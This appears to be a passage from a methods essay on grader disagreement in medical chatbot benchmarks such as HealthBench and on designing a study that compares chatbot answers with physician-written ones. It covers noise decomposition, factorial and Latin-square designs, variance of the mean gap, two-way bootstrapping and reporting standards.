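The criterion's share of the variance reflects how much more often replies met some criteria than others. The physician's share reflects differences in how lenient physicians were on average. That share was 2.4%, so a typical physician's pass rate was six or seven percentage points above or below the mean.

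### Why a small physician share doesn't mean agreement

If two physicians grade the same 100 replies and each fails 23, with no overlap, both pass 77%. Neither is stricter, so the physician's share of the variance is zero, yet they disagree on 46 replies. The 2.4% therefore rules out large differences in average strictness but gives almost no information about whether physicians pass the same replies.

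For the same reason, removing unusually strict or lenient graders hardly reduces disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% residual includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no separate term for the individual case. Reading it as the amount of disagreement would therefore also be wrong. If one reply tells a parent to go to hospital and another doesn't, two physicians may agree perfectly about both, but the difference between the grades for the two replies still goes into the residual.

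A rough calculation separates disagreement over the same case from real differences between replies. A pair of grades that splits (1 and 0) has a variance of 0.5, and a pair that matches has none. With 22.5% of pairs split, the average variance within a pair is about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore makes up around 60% of the total, and real differences between replies a little over 20%. Disagreement is still by far the largest component, though smaller than 81.8%.

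Most of the obvious factors explained little of the disagreement. The criterion being graded accounted for 15.8% of the variance in grades but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed in 19% to 30% of cases, depending on the subject of the criterion, and most often on criteria about seeking context. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

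Physicians agreed more about clearly good and clearly bad replies than about borderline ones. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured a reply's quality from the same physicians' grades. When they used a measure that left out the case being assessed, quality explained about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

### Missing context

The most useful finding is about missing information. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed on each type.

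| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Graders split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% | comparison group |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. They were 0.39 in the top row (28.0 ÷ 72.0) and 0.15 in the bottom row (13.2 ÷ 86.8), so the odds were about two and a half times as high when information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous.

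The middle row is more surprising, because one might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. Perhaps they agree in those cases that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. When facts about the patient are missing, graders may picture different patients, as with the question about a fever, or disagree about whether the chatbot should have asked for those facts. The re-analysis can't test either explanation.

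Another set of tags recorded whether a conversation contained enough context. Graders disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough, an odds ratio of 1.56. This difference is smaller than the one for the previous set of tags, but in the same direction.

The conversations with missing information were not chosen at random, so they may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as in the criteria that applied to them. An experiment would add the missing facts to a random half of these conversations and see whether disagreement fell.

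The uncertainty tags also explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. That understates their possible practical importance, since even a strong influence usually explains little of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome. If adding the facts lowered the rate in the top row to 13.2%, the split rate for all the tagged cases would fall by nearly a third, from about 19% to 13%. We don't know whether it would fall that far, and most of the disagreement would remain even if it did.

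Exactly two physicians graded each case in 94.1% of cases, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell which one held the unusual view. No physician graded the same case twice, so some disagreements may reflect inconsistency in a physician's own grading rather than a lasting difference of opinion between the two.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Borgohain and Mariathas describe disagreement with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the same terms to cancer doctors. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of the errors:

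mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an answer deserves a 4 and three graders give it 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 3, so the bias is −1 and the squared bias is 1. The variance of the scores is 0.67. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, and their mean, 1.67, is the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

Noise has two parts, level noise and pattern noise, and their squares add up to the square of the total noise. Level noise comes from some graders being stricter than others overall. Pattern noise comes from graders reacting differently to particular cases. For example, a physician who once missed a case of meningitis might grade most answers generously but fail any answer about fever that doesn't mention a stiff neck. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or a rushed afternoon.

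In these terms, the 2.4% attributed to the physician in the HealthBench grades is level noise. Part of the residual comes from real differences between replies, so Borgohain and Mariathas overstate pattern and occasion noise when they attribute all of it to those two sources.

Separating occasion noise from a physician's settled views requires having the physician grade the same answers again. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, the second reading matched the first only 53% of the time. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe a similar survey of surgeons. On 12 of 19 cases, at least a fifth of the surgeons' opinions changed when they saw the case again. These tasks differ from grading a chatbot's reply, but the results suggest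 that a physician's grade may also change on a second reading.

### Should researchers average disagreement away?

Occasion noise is variation in the grades a physician would give the same answer at different times. There is little reason to preserve it, because it doesn't reflect a considered view. The dispute is about disagreements that persist after physicians have had time to think.

Kahneman defined noise as unwanted variability. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he said that the concept applies mainly where an organisation uses interchangeable people and wants their judgments to agree, and gave emergency-room physicians as an example. A patient's treatment shouldn't depend on who is on duty, and by the same reasoning a chatbot's score shouldn't depend on who grades it. Averaging several grades brings the score closer to the one a large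 panel would give.

Averaging works best when graders judge independently. Wahid and colleagues warn that experts who discuss a case before judging it can influence one another and spread a mistake, and suggest that each expert write down a view before the discussion. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the graders share. The three graders in the example above average 3 for an answer that deserves a 4, and adding more graders with the same bias would not correct the score.

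The opposing view comes mostly from people who study the labels used to train and test AI. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that treating variation as noise assumes a single correct label, when some questions have several plausible answers. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, extend the argument to medicine and reply directly to Kahneman that differing opinions can be a source of richness as well as noise. They cite kappa values below 0.3 for grading ovarian cancer slides and for some readings of brain and heart recordings. They add that most graders may be wrong on a hard case and the real experts may be in the minority, so a majority vote can make a common mistake the official answer.

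Preserving disagreement has drawbacks, which Basile and colleagues acknowledge. It takes more graders, and physicians are expensive. Without a single correct answer, it is harder to measure how well a model did. A minority grade may also simply be wrong, and preserving it then treats a mistake as a legitimate opinion.

The two sides partly agree. Kahneman accepted that diversity is valuable among film reviewers and in teams whose members contribute different expertise. Basile and colleagues' approach has a "weak" version, in which researchers collect many labels and then combine them into one, and a "strong" version, which keeps every label throughout. The remaining dispute is over which medical judgments have a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a seven-week-old with a fever needs emergency care, but there may be none to whether a reply should include a backup plan that some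 clinicians find prudent and others burdensome.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to help judge whether graders disagree because the items are difficult or because their viewpoints differ. Graders label some items, then judge one another's labels. If they mostly struggle with the same items, the task can be treated as if each item had one correct label, and combining the labels makes sense. If certain graders consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, the disagreement looks more like a difference of viewpoint.

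Chew and colleagues applied their framework to an existing set of labels and found that the results depended heavily on how an error was defined. Four people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, then reviewed the labels two months later. When an error meant departing from the consensus, errors varied much more between items than between people. When it meant giving a label that the same person later rejected, errors varied much more between people, and the item hardly mattered. The task wasn't medical and had only four labellers, but the same reversal could happen with physicians' grades.

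### What each view means for a score

Suppose five physicians score two answers from 1 to 5. The first answer gets five 3s, and the second gets 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Both average 3, so a researcher who reports only the average treats them as equal. Reporting the individual scores would show that two physicians thought the second answer was very poor, and the researcher could then look for the reason. If those two are paediatricians and the patient is a baby, their view probably deserves more weight than the average gives it.

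Majority voting can discard most warnings of harm. In the German forum study, 16 ChatGPT answers were flagged as potentially harmful, 15 of them by only one of the three specialists. Only one answer would count as harmful under a majority vote, compared with 16 if a single flag were enough. Some of those 15 flags may have been mistakes, but a single specialist may also notice a danger that two colleagues miss.

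Adding a grader to break ties doesn't remove this difficulty. In the larger part of their study, Philipp and colleagues had two physicians mark each of 18,000 answers and brought in a third when there was no majority. The third physician settled 91.6% of the 2,770 unresolved answers. But with only two possible marks, a third vote always breaks a one-against-one tie, so the high rate isn't evidence that the marks were right.

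Disagreement among physicians also limits the measured accuracy of an automated grader. When two physicians split, any yes-or-no verdict matches one and contradicts the other. Physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so even the best possible grader would match only about 89% of their individual grades. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases where physicians agreed and cases where they split, so that readers can tell whether a model made an error or matched the minority view.

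Averaging physicians' grades is reasonable for estimating the overall gap between a model and physicians, provided the graders work independently, but it is a poor way to handle possible harm because one well-founded objection may matter more than four good scores. If researchers publish every grade with an anonymous label for each grader, readers can calculate the averages and also examine individual grades.

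## A study design that controls scenario, audience and variation

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues suggested how a later study could improve on their test of Med-PaLM 2. Physicians would write for an explicit clinical scenario and a described recipient, several physicians would answer each question, and researchers would measure the variation between physicians and between answers by the same physician. Singhal and colleagues did not specify how many physicians the study would need or what its graders should see. The design below specifies both, with 100 lay questions and ten physicians writing the answers.

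### Four versions of each question

The researcher prepares four versions of each question that differ only in what the writer learns about the patient and the recipient. This is a factorial design, which includes every combination of the two factors. Here are the four versions of "Is a fever of 39 degrees something to worry about?"

| | No recipient described | Recipient described |
|---|---|---|
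| No clinical scenario | The question alone | The question, plus "The reader reads English slowly and tends to fear the worst" |
| Full clinical scenario | The question, plus "The patient is 58, had chemotherapy nine days ago, and lives an hour from the hospital without a car" | The question, plus both descriptions |

The physicians and the model receive identical text, including any instructions about length. The description of the recipient must not reveal clinical facts. If it included the reader's fear that the cancer is spreading, the writer would learn about the cancer, and the top right version, which is meant to have no scenario, would have one. That version resembles what Google's physicians received in the Med-PaLM 2 study.

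The scenarios should also include both patients who are in danger and patients who are not. If every patient is in danger, a writer who always says "go to hospital" will do well without using any judgement. Some of the patients with fever should be otherwise healthy adults with flu, ideally in about the proportion found among people who ask such questions.

### Who writes and who grades

Each of the ten authors answers all four versions of every question. An author who has read about the chemotherapy patient can't forget her when answering the bare question, so the versions without a scenario have to come first. A gap of at least a month between versions would help keep authors from retyping their earlier answers. Radiology studies have a similar problem when one radiologist reads the same patient's images twice, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that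 they often separate the two readings by at least a month.

A drawback of this fixed order is that the physicians may be more practised or more bored by the last round. Adding a few new bare questions to that round would show whether practice or boredom had changed their answers.

Some physicians also answer about 20 of the cases again later, in the same version as before, to measure how much each physician's own answers vary. *HugAgent* (2025), a test of how well AI models predict individual people's reasoning, similarly retested 13 of its participants after 14 days.

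The graders are other physicians, who rate each answer independently and don't know who wrote it. They should see the full scenario and the description of the recipient with every answer, even when the writer saw only the bare question. Otherwise both the answers and the grading standard would change between versions, and a difference in scores could come from either. An answer to the bare question gets a high score if it would have served the patient in the scenario, for example by naming chemotherapy as an exception.

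A sample of the bare answers should also go to graders who see only the bare question, as in most existing studies. Comparing the two sets of grades would show how much graders in those studies misjudge answers because they have to imagine the patient.

### What a change in the gap measures

The gap is the model's average score minus the physicians' average score. Suppose the study produces these invented results on a 5-point scale:

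| Version | Model | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Recipient only | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Scenario only | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Scenario and recipient | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |

Adding the scenario to the bare question raises the model's score by 0.3 and the physicians' by 0.7, so the gap shrinks by 0.4. Two thirds of the model's original lead came from the physicians' greater difficulty in writing for an unknown patient. The questions, authors, model, graders and scale are the same in both versions, so none of them can explain the change. If graders give the model an extra 0.2 for its polished style in every version, that bonus raises both gaps equally and doesn't affect the difference between them.

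A bonus that differs between versions would not cancel out. For instance, physicians might write longer answers once they know the patient, and score higher because of the length. The researcher needs to record the length of every answer and check whether the difference in length also changed between versions.

The four versions also show whether the effect of one kind of context depends on the other. In the table, describing the recipient widens the gap by 0.1 when there is no scenario and narrows it by 0.1 when there is one, so the average effect of zero hides both changes. Perhaps a reading level by itself helps the model more than it helps physicians, but helps physicians more once they have definite advice to explain.

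### The variance of the mean gap

Another set of questions, authors and ratings would have produced a somewhat different gap. For one version of the questions, with *Q* questions, *A* authors who answer all of them, and *R* ratings per answer, the variance of the average gap is

variance = *T*/*Q* + *S*/*A* + *I*/(*QA*) + (*E*/(*QR*)) × (1 + 1/*A*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the study's result typically falls from the true gap. Each term in the variance comes from one source of random variation.

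*T* is the variance of the gap across questions. The model may be far ahead on questions about medicines and behind on questions about rashes, so the result depends on which questions the researcher chose. Averaging over *Q* questions divides this variance by *Q*.

*S* is the variance between authors. Some physicians write better answers than others on nearly every question. Having each author answer more questions doesn't change these general differences, so only more authors can average them out. The term is therefore *S*/*A*.

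*I* is the author-by-question variance, which arises because a physician who is average overall may be excellent on fever and poor on back pain. Each pairing of an author with a question has its own deviation, and averaging over all *QA* pairings divides *I* by *QA*.

*E* is rating error, the part of a single rating that another rating of the same answer would not reproduce. The model's *Q* answers, with *R* ratings each, contribute *E*/(*QR*), and the physicians' *QA* answers, also with *R* ratings each, contribute *E*/(*QAR*). The last term is the sum of the two. Adding physician authors doesn't reduce the model's contribution, because they are all compared with the same model answers.

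The four terms can be added only if the sources of luck are independent. The formula also assumes that the questions and authors are random samples from the populations the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Ten volunteers from one teaching hospital are not a random sample of physicians, and no formula can correct for that. If the model answers each question only once, *T* includes the model's variation from run to run.

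The assumption most likely to fail is that rating errors are independent. A grader's overall strictness cancels out in the gap, but a preference for long, structured answers favours the model across questions. If graders differ in how much they favour the model, with variance *L*, the formula needs another term, *L*/*G*, where *G* is the number of graders, assuming they split the work equally. With *L* at 0.04 and four graders, this term adds 0.01, and more questions wouldn't reduce it. A preference shared by all the graders is worse, because it shifts the gap without adding to the variance.

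### More questions or more authors

This example applies the formula to invented values, with *T* = 0.36, *S* = 0.09, *I* = 0.25, *E* = 0.49 and one rating per answer. An *S* of 0.09 means that authors' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is modest on a 5-point scale.

| Questions | Authors | *T*/*Q* | *S*/*A* | *I*/(*QA*) | Rating error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
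| 100 | 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0900 | 0.0025 | 0.0098 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0900 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0036 | 0.0090 | 0.0003 | 0.0054 | 0.14 |

With one author, 85% of the variance comes from the choice of author. Asking that author ten times as many questions lowers the standard error only from 0.33 to 0.30, where it would stay no matter how many more were added. Having ten authors answer the original 100 questions lowers it to 0.14.

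The studies in the last two rows both require 1,000 physician answers, but the one with ten authors and 100 questions is more precise. It also requires less grading, because it has 100 model answers instead of 1,000. If the model led by 0.4, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.0 with one author and 1,000 questions, and from about 0.1 to 0.7 with ten authors and 100 questions. Only the second result would be good evidence that the model outperforms physicians in general.

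Psychologists face the same limit when a sample of people responds to a sample of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that if one sample stays small, enlarging the other raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which can be well below 100%. In one research area they mention, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge.

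Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from five radiologists who had read two kinds of heart scan from 114 patients. They calculated how large a new study would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in accuracy. A study with six radiologists would need 170 patients, and one with five would need 213. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

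The effect of context is easier to measure than the gap itself. Judd and colleagues explain that when the same people take part in both conditions, each person's general level cancels out of the comparison. The remaining variation comes from differences in how much each author gains from the scenario, which are probably smaller than the differences in how well they write overall.

Suppose the variances of the change are 0.20 between questions, 0.02 between authors and 0.20 for author-by-question differences. With 100 questions and ten authors, the standard error of the change is 0.12. It would be 0.19 if different authors had answered different questions in each version. Most of the remaining variance is rating error, so collecting three ratings per answer would lower the standard error from 0.12 to 0.09, while doubling the number of authors would hardly change it.

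### Why resampling questions is not enough

Researchers often estimate a standard error by bootstrapping. They draw questions at random from their set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with. They calculate the gap for that new set, repeat the process thousands of times, and measure how much the gap varies.

If one physician wrote every answer, that physician's general level is the same in every new set, so the spread between sets doesn't reflect *S*. With the values above and 100 questions, the bootstrap would give a standard error of about 0.13 when the true one is 0.33. With 1,000 questions, it would give 0.04 when the true one is 0.30. The larger study would therefore look much more precise than the smaller one when it is only slightly more precise.

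Resampling questions accounts for variation among physicians if a different physician wrote each answer, because drawing a new question then also draws a new physician. The r/AskDocs study may have met this condition, if its 195 exchanges came from 195 physicians, but Google's study probably didn't. For the Google study, Singhal and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with 10,000 rounds of bootstrapping and don't mention resampling physicians. If a few physicians wrote most of the answers, those intervals are too narrow for a claim about physicians in general, though they may be fine for a claim about the physicians who took part.

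*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a simple remedy. The researcher arranges the scores in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each author, then draws rows and columns separately, allowing repeats in both. The new data set contains the scores where the chosen rows and columns cross. Earlier work had proved that no bootstrap can be exactly right for data of this kind, but Owen shows that this one usually gives intervals that are only slightly too wide. For the study with 100 questions and ten authors, it would on average give the correct 0.14.

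Ignoring this structure can cause very large errors in large data sets. In Owen's example of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling individual ratings would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

The same method can cover graders, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the analysis to data with three or more such factors. When the researcher draws a question, the sample should include all four versions of it, because they are not four independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on two popular AI tests, standard errors that allowed for related questions could be more than three times as large as those that treated every question as separate.

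If one physician wrote all the baseline answers, resampling cannot show how much physicians vary, because there is nobody else to draw. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers in a radiology study that is meant to apply to other readers. With fewer, they would treat the readers as fixed and limit the conclusion to those people. The same advice suits physicians who write baseline answers, and a study with two of them can still legitimately report that the model scored higher than those two.

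### What the full design costs

If ten physicians each answer 100 questions in four versions, they will write 4,000 answers. The model adds 400, so the graders have at least 4,400 answers to rate. At the rates in the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, about $5 and six minutes per reply, the physicians' answers would cost $20,000 and take each physician 40 hours, excluding the work of writing the scenarios and grading. Physicians who look things up would take longer. At half an hour per answer, the writing would take 2,000 hours in total.

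A Latin square reduces this by showing each author every question only once. The researcher divides the questions into four sets of 25 and 12 authors into four groups of three. One group gets the first set with nothing added, the second set with a recipient, the third set with a scenario and the fourth set with both. The other groups get the same sets with the versions shifted by one, two or three places. Three authors therefore answer each version of each question, and each author answers 25 questions in each version. *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers*, a study of reading, used the same arrangement to show every word in every condition but only once to each participant.

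This design needs 1,200 physician answers instead of 4,000. With the invented values, the standard error of the change from bare question to scenario rises only from 0.12 to 0.14. No physician sees a question twice, so knowing about the chemotherapy from the scenario can't affect an answer to the bare version, and the study doesn't need a month's wait between versions. However, the researcher can't see how one physician's answer to a question changes when the scenario is added. Estimates of variation among physicians are also less precise, because there are three answers to compare instead of ten. For most purposes this is probably the better design, even for a researcher who has the resources to run the full one.

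A researcher who cares more about the size of the gap than the effect of context needs only the version with both descriptions. The remaining choice is how to divide the questions. In each row of this table, ten authors write 100 answers each, and the other values are the same as before.

| Authors per question | Questions | Answers to grade | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.14 |
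| 5 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.10 |

Spreading the physicians over more questions makes the estimate of the average gap more precise, as Judd and colleagues found for experiments in general. But estimating variation among physicians requires at least two per question, which hardly reduces precision compared with one. The drawback is having to write 500 scenarios.

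Dropping the version that describes the recipient but not the scenario saves a quarter of the work in the full design. Without it, the study cannot show whether the recipient's description matters when there is no scenario, but that is a small loss unless the aim is to reinterpret older studies.

Dropping versions becomes more useful with more factors. A limit on length would double the number of versions to eight. A fractional design could use four of the eight, chosen so that each factor is present in two of them. The effect of the scenario could not then be separated from any joint effect of the recipient and the length limit. Researchers accept this when a full design would be too large. In *Emotional expression in music*, an experiment with seven musical features, testing every combination would have required 14,400 trials, so the researchers gave up measuring complicated joint effects.

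A small pilot is worthwhile for any of these designs because all the standard errors above depend on invented variances, and *S* matters most. Ten physicians who each answer the same 20 questions, with two ratings per answer, would give a first estimate of all four variances. The second rating is needed to separate rating error from author-by-question variance.

### Parts that researchers have already carried out

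No published study seems to have used the whole design, but researchers have tried most of its parts. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, each with a summary of the patient's record. In Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-4 drafts, pairs of radiation oncologists answered 56 messages from the same invented patients. Neither study varied the amount of context.

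Malaviya and colleagues varied scenario detail and separated what the graders knew from what the writers knew, but all their writers were language models. In the preventive care study by Avnat and colleagues, the surveyed physicians rated the same patients under two lengths of visit. This came close to answering two versions of a scenario, but the physicians did not write answers.

Google kept most of its graders separate from its authors. Pathologists and surgeons have judged the same cases twice, but no one seems to have measured how much a physician's answer changes when the same physician answers a lay question twice.

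Medical imaging has the most developed statistical methods for this kind of study. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a review of how regulators assess AI for reading scans, says that both readers and cases should represent their populations and that the analysis should account for variation in both. A physician baseline is the same kind of comparison, with authors in place of readers and questions in place of cases, so there is no obvious reason to hold it to a lower standard.

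### What to report about the authors

Readers can judge a physician baseline only if they know who wrote it and how. The most detailed list of what to report is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reports on whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Three of its items concern human baselines, and each has a minimum level and a higher level for full credit. The last column of the table adds what a physician baseline also needs.

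| Subject | Minimum | Full credit | For physician-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias | Specialty, country, usual type of practice, number of answers each |
| Results | Summary statistics for the humans | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests | Spread between authors, and results for each version of the questions |
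| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems | Exact text shown to the authors, word limits, and whether they could use AI |

Time spent is especially informative when, as in Google's study, physicians have no time limit but write very short answers.

McCaslin and colleagues take several points from a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues on rigour in human baselines. One is that researchers should set the number of participants by a power calculation, which estimates the sample needed to detect a difference of a given size. Another is that researchers sometimes shorten or modify a test for humans to save money, which makes the results less comparable. A study that gives physicians 100 questions and the model 1,000 should say so and compare the two on the 100 questions that both answered.

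Reporting of this kind is easy to neglect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three leading AI developers against the standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but they reported many others inconsistently and a few not at all.

The chatbot side of the comparison needs the same care. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* reports that the CHART guideline for studies of chatbot health advice emphasises exact model identifiers and saved responses. The paper also notes that one chatbot name can refer to different underlying models over time.

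The researcher should also register the main comparison, including the version of the questions and the physician bar, before collecting any scores. Four versions and three possible bars give 12 ways to compute a lead, and a researcher who picks one afterwards can usually find a flattering result. Every published answer and score should carry an anonymous code for its author, because others need those codes to calculate *S* or check the standard error.
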